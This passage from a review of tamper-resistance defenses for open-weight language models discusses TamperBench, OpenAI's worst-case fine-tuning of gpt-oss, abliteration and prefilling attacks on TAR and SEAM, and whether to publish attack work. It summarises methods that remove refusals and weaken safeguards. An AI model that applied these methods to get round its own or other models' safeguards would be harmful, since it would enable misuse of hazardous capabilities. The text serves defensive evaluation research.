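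A program tries 40 combinations of settings for every pair of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in total. For each pair, it keeps the most harmful result that lowers MMLU-Pro by no more than 10%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. Competing objectives, a form of jailbreak-tuning, was the most effective attack on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. Smaller searches on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

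The choice between average and worst case also affects comparisons between models. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base version 0.84, which suggests that post-training made it somewhat harder to attack. Under the most successful attack, the scores were 0.85 and 0.89, about half the difference. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions, so neither kind of model is reliably safer.

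Among the published defended models, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst score, by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Incorrectly formatted answers account for 0.08 of this drop, and wrong answers account for the rest.

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defenses to three models, using the default settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster, SDD and two other defenses ended with average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The defenses T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and harmfulness after the malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

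The 10% limit is looser than it appears. It is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model needs a score of only about 0.16 to pass, while the undefended model needs about 0.41 after an attack. This makes TAR easier to attack successfully than it would be under a common threshold. The capability score also comes from only 560 questions. For a model that scores 0.45, chance typically moves the result by about 0.02, and the limit allows a drop of only 0.045. With 40 trials per attack, some results probably pass by luck.

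TamperBench adapts the settings of its attacks to each model, but the attacks are not defense-aware, because none of them is based on an analysis of how a particular defense works. In the terms used earlier, TamperBench is a wider search. It defeated nearly everything it tested, and these failures are more damaging because the attacker needed no knowledge of the defenses. The published results cover only defenses that rely on refusal, so they don't show how models with filtered training data would do.

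### Testing what an attacker would gain

If every known safeguard can fail, a developer about to publish a model, unlike a researcher studying a defense, needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a 2025 paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, treats attacks as a way to measure what a model can do. Hossain and colleagues take their definition of tampering from this paper. It covers changes to a model's weights or internal representations.

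Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Most academic tests assume a far weaker attacker, who trains for about an hour on one GPU.

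The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's other abilities. For biology, they also trained the model on specialized material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

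OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below that level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally did better than other open-weight models, though on most of the tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model also scored below o3 overall in cybersecurity. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

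Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not give those models the same fine-tuning or browsing tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The additional danger from gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the measured difference. This known bias makes the comparison cautious as a basis for a release decision.

On the other hand, even OpenAI's best effort gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better training method and apply it to the same weights. OpenAI also both ran the test and decided on the release, and outsiders cannot check the fine-tuned models because it kept them private. It may have had good reason to do so, but an independent evaluator would have to repeat an expensive experiment.

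The experiment also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After they removed o4-mini's refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as it on biology, so halving those datasets evidently had little effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters removed nearly all the relevant documents.

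A developer's worst-case test and a test of a defense can lead to different decisions about the same model. If the model adds little to what is already available even after a full attack, releasing it may be reasonable even with a weak defense. If it adds a great deal, the developer has to rely on the defense and needs much stronger evidence that the defense works.

### Attacks outside the claim

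Attackers don't have to fine-tune a model to get harmful answers from it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models defended with TAR and SEAM against two methods that involve no gradient training. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing, and prefilling writes the start of the model's answer. According to the paper, these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16 and 96%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

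Abliteration did most of the damage. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered:

| Model | Benchmark | No attack | One edit, chosen in advance | Best of 96 edits for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | BeaverTails | 13% | not reported | 85% |
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Undefended | AdvBench | 5% | not reported | 97% |
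| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| Undefended | HarmBench | 7% | not reported | 97% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

The result for SEAM is convincing. A single edit raised the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails from 2% to 58%. When Kuo and colleagues applied one such edit to all inputs, the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. When the attacker could choose from 96 edits, SEAM did only 1 to 12 points better than no defense.

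The evidence about TAR is harder to interpret. The TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench prompts before any attack, so the "below 10%" in the summary doesn't apply there. On BeaverTails, a single edit had almost no effect, and the rise to 26% came from counting a prompt as broken if any of the 96 edits worked. A fair comparison would also give the unattacked model 96 tries. For both AdvBench and HarmBench, the paper reports two different results for what should be the same full search, and the two HarmBench results are 44 points apart. In another of the paper's experiments, abliteration succeeded against a TAR model on 83% of BeaverTails prompts.

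Kuo and colleagues also trained these models themselves. They used the version of TAR that tries to preserve refusals and simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the biology version described earlier. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the biology version keeps hazardous knowledge out of reach.

Whether a test is fair depends on its purpose. TAR's developers claimed that it resists fine-tuning, and a successful attack that doesn't use fine-tuning doesn't refute that claim.

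Kuo and colleagues argue that their attacks are nevertheless in scope, because TAR and SEAM are supposed to prevent the misuse of open weights, and anyone who has the weights can use these attacks. They add that attackers would probably try methods that need so few resources before they try fine-tuning. This is a good argument about releasing a model. A developer who publishes a model because it resists fine-tuning gains very little safety if an attack that needs fewer resources has the same result.

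An evaluator can settle most of this by judging separately whether the defense met its stated claim and whether the model is safe to release to people who will use any method available. On current evidence, a model defended with SEAM is not safe to release to such people, whether or not SEAM met its stated claim. Because the edit taught the model nothing, the attack also shows that SEAM only restricts access to knowledge the model still has.

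Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, a defense that trains the model against simulated abliteration. On a small Gemma model, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. Used alone on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it made no difference against a fine-tuning attack. The main test used the same kind of attack as the training, which is a common weakness of defenses trained on simulated attacks.

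### Publishing the results

A paper that explains why a defense fails can help attackers as well as developers. Zloczower and colleagues favor publication, arguing that the ingredients of their attacks are already public and that silence would leave people trusting defenses that don't work. Wallace and colleagues make a similar judgment about their own method, which they describe only in general terms.

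The first argument is strong for attacks that remove refusals. People can already download "uncensored" versions of many open models, so another description of how to make one adds little. The argument is weaker for attacks that add dangerous knowledge, because those attacks depend on hazardous training material like the documents that *Deep Ignorance* withheld.

Researchers differ in how much of their attack work they release. Zloczower and colleagues use only existing public datasets and plan to publish their code, but they keep the attacked models private. Wallace and colleagues also withhold their models. Qi and colleagues published their code, and Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench as a toolkit that anyone can run. A toolkit lets developers test a defense before they rely on it, but it also automates an attacker's search for effective settings. That risk seems acceptable for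 small models with little dangerous knowledge. Releasing settings tuned to a highly capable model that people can already download would be harder to justify.

Attack results can be wrong too, and withholding details makes the errors harder to find. The conflicting TAR figures in Kuo and colleagues' paper are one example, and readers noticed the problem with TAR's original evaluation only because outsiders could rerun it. A researcher who keeps the exact settings private can still publish the claim under test, the attack budget, the number of attempts including failures, the worst and average results, the capability limit and the results for the undefended control. The researcher could also share the code with other evaluators and the defense's developers on request.

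Contacting the developers before publication also improves the result. Qi and colleagues checked with the developers of RepNoise and TAR that their own implementations of the methods were correct, and at the TAR team's request they reported most results for the corrected model. Advance notice is less useful here than for ordinary software, where a company can send out a fix. It mainly helps with models the developer has not yet released.
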